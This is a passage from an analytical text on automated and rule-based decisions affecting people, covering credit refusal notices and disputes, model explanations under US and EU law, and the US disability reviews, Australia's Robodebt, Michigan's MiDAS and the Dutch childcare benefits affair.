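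The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, amended in 1976, bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, colour, sex, national origin and age, although certain scoring systems may consider age. It also requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that notices giving these reasons make lending decisions more transparent and help protect applicants against discrimination.

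A lender has 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons it gives for a refusal must be factors it scored, and it can't leave out a main one just because it looks odd. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile". If a lender uses both a score and a loan officer's judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. An officer who turns down someone with a passing score therefore can't give the score as the reason.

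### Errors and disputes

Mithal gave the subcommittee the results of an FTC study, reported in 2012, in which trained associates helped 1,001 people check 2,968 credit files for possible mistakes and encouraged them to dispute any that mattered. Of the 262 people who filed a dispute, 206 got a change to their file. Credit scores changed for 129 people, or 13 per cent of everyone in the study, and 5 per cent of everyone in the study moved into a better risk tier, where loans would probably have cost them less. Only one person in 250 saw a score move by more than 100 points.

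The industry's response to the study, *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate* (PR Newswire), said errors were few and had little effect, and cited a CFPB finding that only 1.3 to 3.9 per cent of consumers file a dispute. But in the FTC's study, 26 per cent filed one after somebody went through their files with them. The methods differ, but such a large gap suggests that many errors go uncorrected because nobody looks for them, which is the missing feedback pattern.

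The FTC's figures may be too high. People who suspected a mistake may have been more eager to take part. The FTC also counted every change as a confirmed error, although a bureau may delete an entry simply because nobody verified it.

The FTC later surveyed 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved. By then 37 accepted that the entry was right, but 84 still thought something in the file was wrong, and half of those 84 planned to drop the dispute.

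Most people who disputed an entry with the FTC's help got some correction, but people who dispute one alone may get little attention. ProPublica (2026) reports that in 2021 TransUnion, one of the three big US bureaus, had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million entries. That is nearly 900 entries per worker each working day, so few disputed entries can have had a careful human review. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

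In January 2025 the CFPB sued Experian, another of the three major credit bureaus. The agency alleges that Experian routinely forwarded disputes to the companies that had supplied the entries and accepted their replies without checking further, even when it had evidence that a company was unreliable. Experian denies this, and the case was still open in early 2026. If the allegation is true, Experian could have counted an entry as verified just because its source had repeated it.

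ProPublica reports that the credit score of Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, fell about 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. The loan's account manager confirmed that she wasn't responsible for it, but all three credit bureaus told her they had verified the debt as hers. She sued them in January 2026.

The right to dispute also seems to depend on whether anyone enforces it. After the Trump administration cut back the CFPB in 2025, the share of complaints filed through the CFPB that Experian resolved in the consumer's favour fell from nearly 20 per cent in 2024 to less than 1 per cent. TransUnion's share had roughly halved by October 2025. Just before the change of president, Equifax, the third bureau, had agreed to a $15 million settlement and a binding order to fix its dispute process, and its share showed no similar fall. The bureaus say that many complaints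 are illegitimate and come from firms that charge people to challenge accurate records. That alone wouldn't explain why Equifax held steady, but its order didn't specifically cover complaints filed through the CFPB, and three companies are too few to show that enforcement made the difference.

### When a stated reason helps

These figures concern disputes, so they don't show how much a notice of reasons adds. A reason is probably most useful when it helps someone find an error in their record. If the late payment in the example belongs to a stranger, a notice that mentions late payments could lead the applicant to correct the error and get the loan. But if the lender compares her with people just above the cut-off and gives only two reasons, the notice would mention card use and time at address, and she wouldn't learn of the error that led to her refusal.

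A reason also helps when the applicant can act on it, such as by paying down a card, or when it reveals that the lender used a forbidden ground. Otherwise it can be a formality. The CFPB lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or how long would have been enough. The applicant doesn't learn her points or the cut-off, whereas the parole board of 1975 gave a prisoner both the points and the range. The notice rule also doesn't require the lender to reconsider.

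The notice can also leave the applicant having to deal with two companies. In the CFPB's sample wording, the lender tells her that the credit bureau "played no part in our decision" and can't supply the specific reasons. The lender knows why it refused her, but the bureau is responsible for her file, and the lender may not know whether the file is accurate.

### One refusal, several explanations

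On a scorecard, heavy card use lowers the score by the same number of points whatever else is in the file. A machine-learning model can use hundreds of inputs and let the effect of one depend on the others. This may improve its predictions, but a factor then has no fixed number of points to compare with an average.

Suppose a lender's model has learned that heavy card use predicts default mainly in people with a short credit history. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 12 per cent.

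| Warning signs in the file | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Late payment only | 10% |
| Heavy card use only | 5% |
| Short history only | 5% |
| Late payment and heavy card use | 11% |
| Late payment and short history | 11% |
| Heavy card use and short history | 16% |
| All three | 20% |

An applicant with all three signs is refused. Adding the signs one at a time to a clean file makes the late payment look like the main reason, since it raises the risk by six percentage points and each of the others raises it by one. Removing them one at a time from the applicant's file gives the opposite order. Removing the late payment lowers the risk only to 16 per cent, which still leads to a refusal, while removing either of the other two lowers it to 11 per cent, which leads to an approval.

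A third method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. It averages a sign's effect over all six orders in which one could add the three signs. For the late payment the effects are 6, 6, 6, 6, 4 and 4, and for each of the others they are 1, 1, 1, 11, 9 and 9. Both lists add up to 32, so all three signs tie with an average of about 5.3 points.

All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so a lender that can choose among them has some freedom over what to tell the applicant. When a model uses hundreds of inputs, the four reasons a notice typically gives may also account for only a small part of the refusal. However, a lender can rerun a model with one fact changed and see whether the result changes, which nobody can reliably do with a loan officer's judgement.

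### The American rules in 2026

The CFPB took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A second circular, published in the Federal Register (2024), dealt with lenders that use AI and the proper use of the sample refusal forms. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with its guidance on how to investigate disputes, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

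The withdrawal removed the regulator's advice but not the duty. The commentary still requires lenders to give the actual main reasons and makes no exception for complex models. A lender that can't say why its model refused someone therefore still has a legal problem, though the CFPB may be less likely to pursue it.

Another change limits what an applicant can do with a reason. Since 1977 the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had included what the NCLC, a consumer law centre, calls an "effects test". It supported claims against lending rules that fell more heavily on a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend this. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the CFPB removed the test effective 21 July 2026, although by the CFPB's own account most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the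 new rule. Some states, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, keep strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. A notice may still reveal a factor that mostly shuts out one group, but the federal regulation no longer supports a challenge based on the factor's effects alone.

### When the score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them and are made solely by automated processing. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. People subject to such a decision can generally give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

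A woman who failed to get a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, asked what information it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions and that its customers decided whom to lend to. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

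The judges wanted to close the gap that the American sample notice leaves open. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it doesn't have the information. The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless an exception applies, and leaves the German court to check whether German law provides a valid one.

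The test is how lenders use the score, not who formally signs. Even if a bank employee approves every refusal, the rule still covers the score if the employee almost always follows it. By the same measure, Kentucky's bail recommendations would probably not count as decisions, because judges departed from them more than half the time. But the ruling sets no percentage, so a lender that departs from one score in five can't be sure whether the rule applies.

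The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what the applicant must then be told. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her showed very good credit. The firm also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An expert for the Vienna court thought she needed her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which that value stayed the same. The expert thought she also needed a year of other scores from the same calculation to check this information against.

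The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. The car-loan applicant would then learn that card use of 70 per cent or less would have won approval, which is far more useful than being told only "card use". This kind of explanation would also help with the invented model, because the lender could name the changes that lead to approval without ranking the causes.

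But an applicant, like CK, can't easily check whether such an explanation is true. If a company invokes a trade secret, the ruling requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access. In Loomis's case, by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let the developer withhold its weights from both Loomis and the judge.

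An Austrian court had already found in CK's favour in October 2019. The city council responsible for enforcing that decision then accepted that Dun & Bradstreet had told her enough, though the company had given her no further information. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, leaving the Vienna court to work out what the company still had to tell her.

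## Benefit cut-offs and debts decided by rule

A lender that wrongly refuses someone denies them money they hoped to have, but a benefits agency that decides wrongly can take away money people already live on, or demand back money they spent years ago. Between 1981 and 2019, the US government, the Australian government and the state of Michigan each did this on a large scale, using fixed rules and ordinary databases without machine learning. Machine learning did play a part in the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

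### The American disability reviews

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability insurance to workers who can no longer support themselves, and state agencies assess the claims. Before 1980, the SSA rechecked only about 150,000 cases a year, mostly of people it had expected to recover or who seemed to be working again. Congress was worried about how fast the rolls had grown, and in 1980 it ordered that everyone whose disability was not permanent be reviewed every three years, starting in January 1982.

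SSA started the new reviews in March 1981, nine months early. *Social Security Disability Benefits Reform Act of 1984*, a history Collins and Erfle wrote from inside the agency, gives two reasons. The General Accounting Office (GAO) had warned in a draft report that as many as one in five disabled workers on the rolls might be ineligible, at a cost of perhaps $2 billion a year, and had urged SSA to put all available resources into removing them. Starting early also spread out the work, because the state agencies would otherwise have faced about 500,000 of the new reviews in a single year.

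SSA chose which cases to review by profile, using facts such as age, the date the benefit began and the total paid so far to find the people least likely to be disabled. The reason so many people lost their benefits was the standard that reviewers then applied, not the profile.

From 1969 to 1976, SSA used a medical improvement standard, under which reviewers checked whether a person's condition had improved since the award. By 1981, reviewers were treating each case as a new application and giving no weight to the earlier finding. For example, a worker who qualified with a damaged spine under the looser criteria of 1974 could fail the stricter test in 1981 on the same medical evidence, and lose the benefit even though the injury had not healed.

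People with mental illnesses did especially badly. A GAO official told a Senate committee in 1983 that state agencies were finding people not disabled enough based on very brief descriptions of their day, such as watching television and fixing basic meals. *Cutting Social Security Disability Benefits Can Backfire Horribly*, published by NOSSCR, an organisation of claimants' representatives, reports that a federal judge found an illegal "covert policy" of revoking benefits from people with mental impairments.

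NOSSCR, citing the Congressional Research Service, reports about 1.2 million reviews, 490,000 termination notices and 200,000 reversals on appeal, which means that 41 per cent of the notices were reversed. Common Dreams' *Social Security Cuts from Reagan Years Being Restored* (1989) reports a later GAO count that also found almost 200,000 people restored, but describes them as almost two-thirds of those who lost benefits. That share implies that only about 300,000 people lost benefits, so the two counts must use different definitions of a loss.

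A state agency could apply its own rules correctly and still be reversed, because the agencies worked mainly from paper, while the judges who heard appeals met the claimants and often used different standards. Some of the terminations were also correct, since GAO had good reason to think that some people on the rolls could work. Still, a procedure whose decisions are reversed this often needs correcting, and an SSA policy prevented much of the correction. When a federal court ruled against its reading of the law, SSA followed the ruling for the people in that case and kept its own reading for everyone else. It argued that it could not run a uniform national programme under conflicting court rulings. Members of Congress replied that the policy forced beneficiaries to fight the same issue over and over. This is an unusual case of missing feedback, because the agency received the information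 and chose not to apply it to other cases.

The checks inside the system also favoured refusal. By 1983 the law required SSA to recheck about two-thirds of the state agencies' decisions to grant benefits, but it set no such requirement for refusals. In October 1983 a Senate subcommittee concluded that SSA was pressing its appeal judges to grant fewer claims, partly by reviewing only the claims they granted and concentrating on judges who granted many. SSA denied applying improper pressure and said these judges had made more errors.

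### A new standard in 1984

Congress held 27 hearings on the reviews. A law signed in January 1983 temporarily let people keep their benefits until a judge heard their appeal. That June the health secretary, Margaret Heckler, temporarily exempted two-thirds of mental impairment cases and told SSA to select cases more randomly instead of by profile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Social Security's Plan to Restore Lost Benefits Snarled in Red Tape*, Heckler halted the reviews in 1984 in anticipation of a new law. President Reagan signed it that October, three years and seven months after the reviews began.

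Under the 1984 Act, SSA can generally end a benefit on medical grounds only if it has substantial evidence that the person's condition has improved and the person can now work. It can also end a benefit without improvement if treatment or training has made work possible, if better tests show a less serious impairment, or if the original award was a mistake. Reviewers must not begin by presuming that the person is or is not disabled. The Act also suspended most reviews of people with mental impairments until SSA had rewritten its criteria, and required the agency to consider the combined effect of several impairments. It extended the right to payments during an appeal, though only temporarily for disability insurance.

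These changes did more than adding another reviewer would have, because a second official applying the 1981 standard would have ended many of the same benefits. The Act also gave new decisions to some people who had already lost their benefits. In early 1985 SSA expected to send at least 100,000 of them notices that they could reapply, and the Los Angeles Times reported that this effort was already having difficulties.

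### How averaging creates a debt

Australia's welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually knows only what an employer paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. From 2015 to 2019, the government's Robodebt scheme estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing the employer's figure equally among the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

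An invented worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$13,000 in all, and claims no benefit. The job then ends, and from January to June the worker earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. In this simplified example, a claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. The employer reports A$13,000 for the financial year.

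| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings (13,000 ÷ 26) | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit allowed on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$400 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$200 |

The worker declared everything correctly and owes nothing, but the scheme calculates an overpayment of A$2,600 over the 13 fortnights without work. It could also add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the bill to A$2,860.

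The employer's total is accurate, but it doesn't show when the worker earned the money. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. For others the errors don't cancel out, because people tend to claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn little. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the later public inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that students are especially exposed to these errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

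### From data match to debt collector

That inquiry, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. According to its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), part of the procedure was old. The Department of Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years. It gave about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year to compliance officers, who checked the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

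Robodebt aimed to process 866,857 mismatches from just three financial years. In its online form, launched fully in September 2016, it worked like this:

1. A computer compared the income that employers had reported with the income that the person had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain. Staff deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number.
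3. If the person did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the system averaged the employer's figure.
4. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the system raised a debt, and a penalty could follow automatically.
5. The department took the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors after people who did not respond.

Compliance officers used to inquire into a mismatch before the department raised a debt, but the department had removed that step. The expected savings depended on removing it, because officers could not have investigated so many files by hand. The budget package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

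But putting a person back in the process would not have been enough. In 2015 the department ran a version in which staff handled the cases manually, and they too relied on the tax office's figure when nobody replied. The old officers had protected people by getting the missing facts themselves.

The scheme instead left people to find those facts themselves, sometimes for periods five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and many letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that most debts would come from averaging. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

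Replying could be as risky as not replying. Some people confirmed the employer's annual total because it was correct, without being warned that the system would then average it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so a person who received one had less information than a federal prisoner with a parole score in 1975.

### Legal doubts

Officials had raised the problem before the scheme began. In November 2014, David Mason, a director at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, refused to support the plan. In an email quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, he called it flawed because averaging "does not accord with legislation", which required a fortnightly assessment. The department's lawyers had similar concerns, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone passed the legal advice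 to Human Services at the time, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal.

In February 2015 Human Services warned its minister, Marise Payne, and the social services minister, Scott Morrison, in a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal risk. They wrote that no new law was needed and, falsely, that the way the government assessed income would stay the same. The Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed this.

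The media reported widely on wrong debts in December 2016 and January 2017, soon after the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. The government defended the scheme and attacked its critics. An in-house lawyer at Social Services wrote an opinion, citing no statute or case, that averaging was permissible as a last resort. Officials gave this opinion to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating, and handed over the contrary advice of 2014 only when pressed. They then falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns.

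Meanwhile, claimants were winning appeals. Beach (2026), in the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, finds that the government kept the scheme running despite numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. As in the American disability reviews, a successful appeal could help one person without changing the rule for others. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, including a system to alert senior officials to important tribunal decisions and a platform to publish them.

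### The end of Robodebt

One claimant, Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court over a debt calculated from averaged income. In November 2019 the government consented to orders that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The scheme ended that month. It had run for more than four years, almost three of them after newspapers exposed it.

According to Justice Beach, the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2021 it settled a class action for A$112 million, in addition to refunding the debts. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents about the scheme, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants used these documents to challenge the settlement as too low.

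In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to that death. About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS. People whose money the government took can either accept A$1,750 without proving a loss or ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the lawyers running the settlement expect to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

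Establishing who was responsible took almost as long. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In June 2024 the NACC decided not to investigate, essentially because it thought an investigation would add nothing in the public interest (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). It opened an investigation in April 2025 and published the results in March 2026.

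NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either of them for prosecution, because their key admissions to investigators can't be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the NACC cleared the other four of corruption, including Morrison, who had since been prime minister.

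The NACC examined particular events and asked whether anyone's conduct had been corrupt. An official cleared of corruption can still be responsible for a harm, and by Dennis Thompson's tests this can be so even if the official deceived no one. The class action had raised a question closer to responsibility, which was whether five senior officials knew that the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Because the government settled, no court will decide that question, and the public will pay the compensation.

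### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system that could find claimants guilty of fraud without human involvement. Government Technology reports that it did so from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, in cases going as far back as 2007. The agency later reviewed both these decisions and many that had involved staff, so the two groups can be compared.

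Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures did not match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name and did not learn what the claim against her was until the end.

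People had 30 days to contest a fraud finding, after which the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages and tax refunds. Michigan Public (2016) reports that the state's auditor found many people had never received a notice. When people did appeal, only 8 per cent of the findings were upheld.

MiDAS is best known for an error rate of 93 per cent. This figure comes from the first batch of cases that the agency rechecked. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the numbers: 20,965 of 22,427 findings were wrong. The full review, which the agency finished in August 2017, covered people who had not appealed, and allows a fairer comparison. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports these results:

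| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A reversal usually meant that the person had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat, so MiDAS was wrong about fraud far more often than about overpayment. The distinction mattered to claimants because the heavy penalties depended on a finding of fraud.

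The agency did not choose at random which cases went to an investigator, so the table does not prove that human review halved the errors. If the agency sent the more suspicious cases, those would have held up better even if the investigators had added nothing. Findings that an investigator had handled still failed 44 per cent of the time, so they were hardly a safe basis for a fraud penalty.

The agency had averaged some people's wages over a whole quarter, which helps to explain why the investigators did not do better. A person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have been working in March. By May 2017 the agency had rechecked 14,454 of the cases that staff had handled and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5 per cent. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance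 fraud determinations* (2017), 72 per cent of those reversals involved averaged wages. The other reversals came to about 13 per cent of the cases rechecked.

The investigators, then, were wrong mostly when they followed the same faulty rule as the computer. Some of the averaging cases may have been real fraud, because the agency reversed them unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often would not. But a state that accuses someone of cheating should have to prove it.

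Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings after 22 months, much sooner than Australia stopped averaging. In February 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit, which made the change part of a formal agreement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). But stopping did not help the people MiDAS had already accused. The agency widened its review to all the cases only after Sander Levin, a member of Congress, demanded it. By then the accusations had also led to criminal cases, and WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases* reports that the state dropped charges against 186 people in July 2017.

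By February 2019 the state had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 residents and was still looking for about 500 others (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had moved to a job on special projects. Her successor, Michelle Beebe, said she wanted to fix the problems, "not to place blame or take credit".

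## Fraud flags and AI drafts in benefits offices

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials enforced a rule at least as harsh as Robodebt's averaging, but also used a model trained on past files to choose which families to check. Most of the damage came from the law and the officials who enforced it, although people often remember the affair as an algorithm scandal.

### How a small error became a large debt

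The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005 and had the tax office run it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the benefit covers between a third and 96 per cent of a family's childcare costs, depending on income. The tax office pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so some families have to give money back.

The tax office treated entitlement as all or nothing. If a parent hadn't signed the childcare contract, or had paid the family's own share late or only in part, the office could reclaim the whole benefit.

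Suppose a parent's childcare costs €15,000 a year and the benefit covers 90 per cent, or €13,500. She should pay the other €1,500 but pays only €1,300. A proportionate rule would count her costs as €14,800 and allow a benefit of €13,320, so she would have to repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she has to repay the full €13,500.

If officials had also labelled her a fraudster, the office automatically treated any debt above €3,000 as proof of intent or gross negligence, without checking what she had intended, and she lost the chance to repay in instalments. According to Amnesty, the office used this threshold only to process thousands of payment plan requests more quickly. Poorer families often owed the most because they had received the most in benefits.

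Dutch families had to prove they were entitled to the money, but officials often refused to tell them which information was wrong or which document was missing. In Robodebt, people at least knew the dispute was about their earnings. Even Dutch parents who sent the right papers could lose the benefit. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the finance ministry admitted that the office sometimes lost evidence or failed to record it properly, and then wrongly cut the benefit.

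Officials also looked for fraud by hand. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The office had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs. Amnesty says this gave staff a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not an accusation was correct.

### What the risk model did

From April 2013 to November 2019 the tax office used a risk classification model for childcare and rent benefits. The ministry's letter describes a monthly routine:

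1. The benefits computer drafted decisions on new claims and on changes to existing ones.
2. The model scored each draft from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of drafts scored below 0.2.
3. The office sent the highest-scoring drafts to caseworkers, as many as they had time to check.
4. While a caseworker checked the file, a new applicant got nothing, sometimes for months. A family already receiving the benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase.
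5. The caseworker compared the claim with the legal requirements, asked for documents if something looked wrong, and then approved, changed or stopped the benefit.

For childcare benefit, the model's inputs included the type of care, the distance between home and childcare, income, earlier benefit debts, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner. They also included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which staff had added partly because of a recent fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because they had found more errors in claims from people who weren't Dutch.

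A person with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, so the government argued that the input did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty replied that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them by nationality. Amnesty's argument is stronger, since the ministry's own letter confirms that a "no" raised the score. The input lost predictive value over the years, and the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. But the model also used the age of a person's citizen number (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022), which is linked to nationality because someone who moves to the country as an adult has a newer number than someone of the same age who was born there.

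The model learned from claims that caseworkers had judged correct or incorrect, later including claims the model had selected for checking. If the office lost a parent's contract and cut her benefit, her file could become an example of an incorrect claim and raise the scores of families like hers. The office also added some randomly chosen files, which would have helped correct for skew in which claims were checked, but not for mistakes in the checking.

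Caseworkers saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. According to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, they received each case with only the person's citizen number. This protected families from one kind of automation bias, because caseworkers could not defer to a score they couldn't see. But they also couldn't notice that a family had been selected for a bad reason, or tell the family why it was under review.

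### Separating the model's harm from the law's

An official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), tested whether caseworkers treated files the model had selected more harshly than other files. Staff who had not worked on the model's cases examined 1,200 files it had selected and 1,200 from other checks, and two outside professors validated the work. The study found no sign of harsher treatment.

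The office treated families poorly in both groups. In the childcare files, 221 families the model had selected did not fully answer a request for documents, and the office reminded only 71 of them. In the comparison group, it reminded 14 of 197. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable, so the result rests mainly on the childcare files. The study also didn't examine whether the decisions were right.

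The model selected nearly 93,000 claims, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and caseworkers reduced or stopped 60 to 70 per cent. Because a claim could be reduced or stopped over a missing document, that percentage doesn't measure how many families were claiming money they weren't entitled to.

The model clearly determined who faced the harsh rule. According to *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, 86 per cent of all childcare applicants had a partner, compared with 23 per cent of those selected. An MP told the Tweede Kamer that 82.3 per cent of a group with the highest scores earned less than €20,000.

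Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports an odds ratio for each method, comparing the odds of selection for people of foreign descent with the odds for other people. A ratio of 8 means that if the odds were 1 to 100 for other people, they were 8 to 100 for people of foreign descent.

| Method | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual fraud hunts by a special team, CAF | 16.10 | Not available |
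| Risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Simple rule: check people with large benefits | 5.60 | 3.52 |

In 2014 officials' manual hunts were about twice as skewed as the model by this measure, and the model was more skewed than the simple rule. Removing nationality from the model wouldn't have solved the problem, because the model's odds ratio was still 5.74 in 2018, when that input had lost much of its influence. Odds ratios can't show why the groups differ, but low income probably explains part of the gap, because people with low incomes receive the largest benefits.

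The model also selected only a minority of the known victims. By early 2024 the compensation office had recognised as victims about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model had selected. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 victims, of whom the model had therefore selected roughly one in eight. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because more of the people selected will have been recognised between the two counts. Even for these people, selection may not have caused the harm. The low share of recognised victims among those selected doesn't show that the model was harmless either, because most of those selected were claiming rent benefit and the compensation scheme is mainly for childcare benefit.

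In the Dutch case, as in the American disability reviews, the standard officials applied did more harm than the method of choosing cases. A fairer model would have spread the losses more evenly, but a proportionate repayment rule would have made most of them small.

### Inquiries and compensation

The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in July 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the tax office permanently abandoned the model that month. That December a parliamentary committee called the treatment of families an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The authority later imposed a €2.75 million fine on another public body, formally on the finance minister, as Computable reports.

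A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, criticised the model more directly. It found that the model had no statistically relevant risk indicators and no correction for bias, and that its use led to unequal treatment and stigma. It also found that officials had treated the model as a way to find fraud, when it was supposed to find claims likely to contain mistakes.

The feedback that might have exposed this came late. The Ministerie van Financiën says that staff regularly evaluated the model's technical performance, its results and the handling of its cases. But it acknowledges that they did not properly consider the model's purpose or its output as a whole until the end of 2019, when an outside committee was investigating. By then the model had been running for more than six years.

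About 69,600 parents have applied for compensation. Palmen reports in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) that the 43,753 recognised victims received about €40,400 on average and at least €30,000 each. Nearly all the main assessments were complete by the end of 2025, but parents had filed 19,903 objections and the office had dealt with only 11,200 of them.

Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, which also delayed help for others. The ministry won't ask for the compensation back. If NRC's sources are right, the official count of victims is much too high, and the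 estimate of the model's share is even less reliable.

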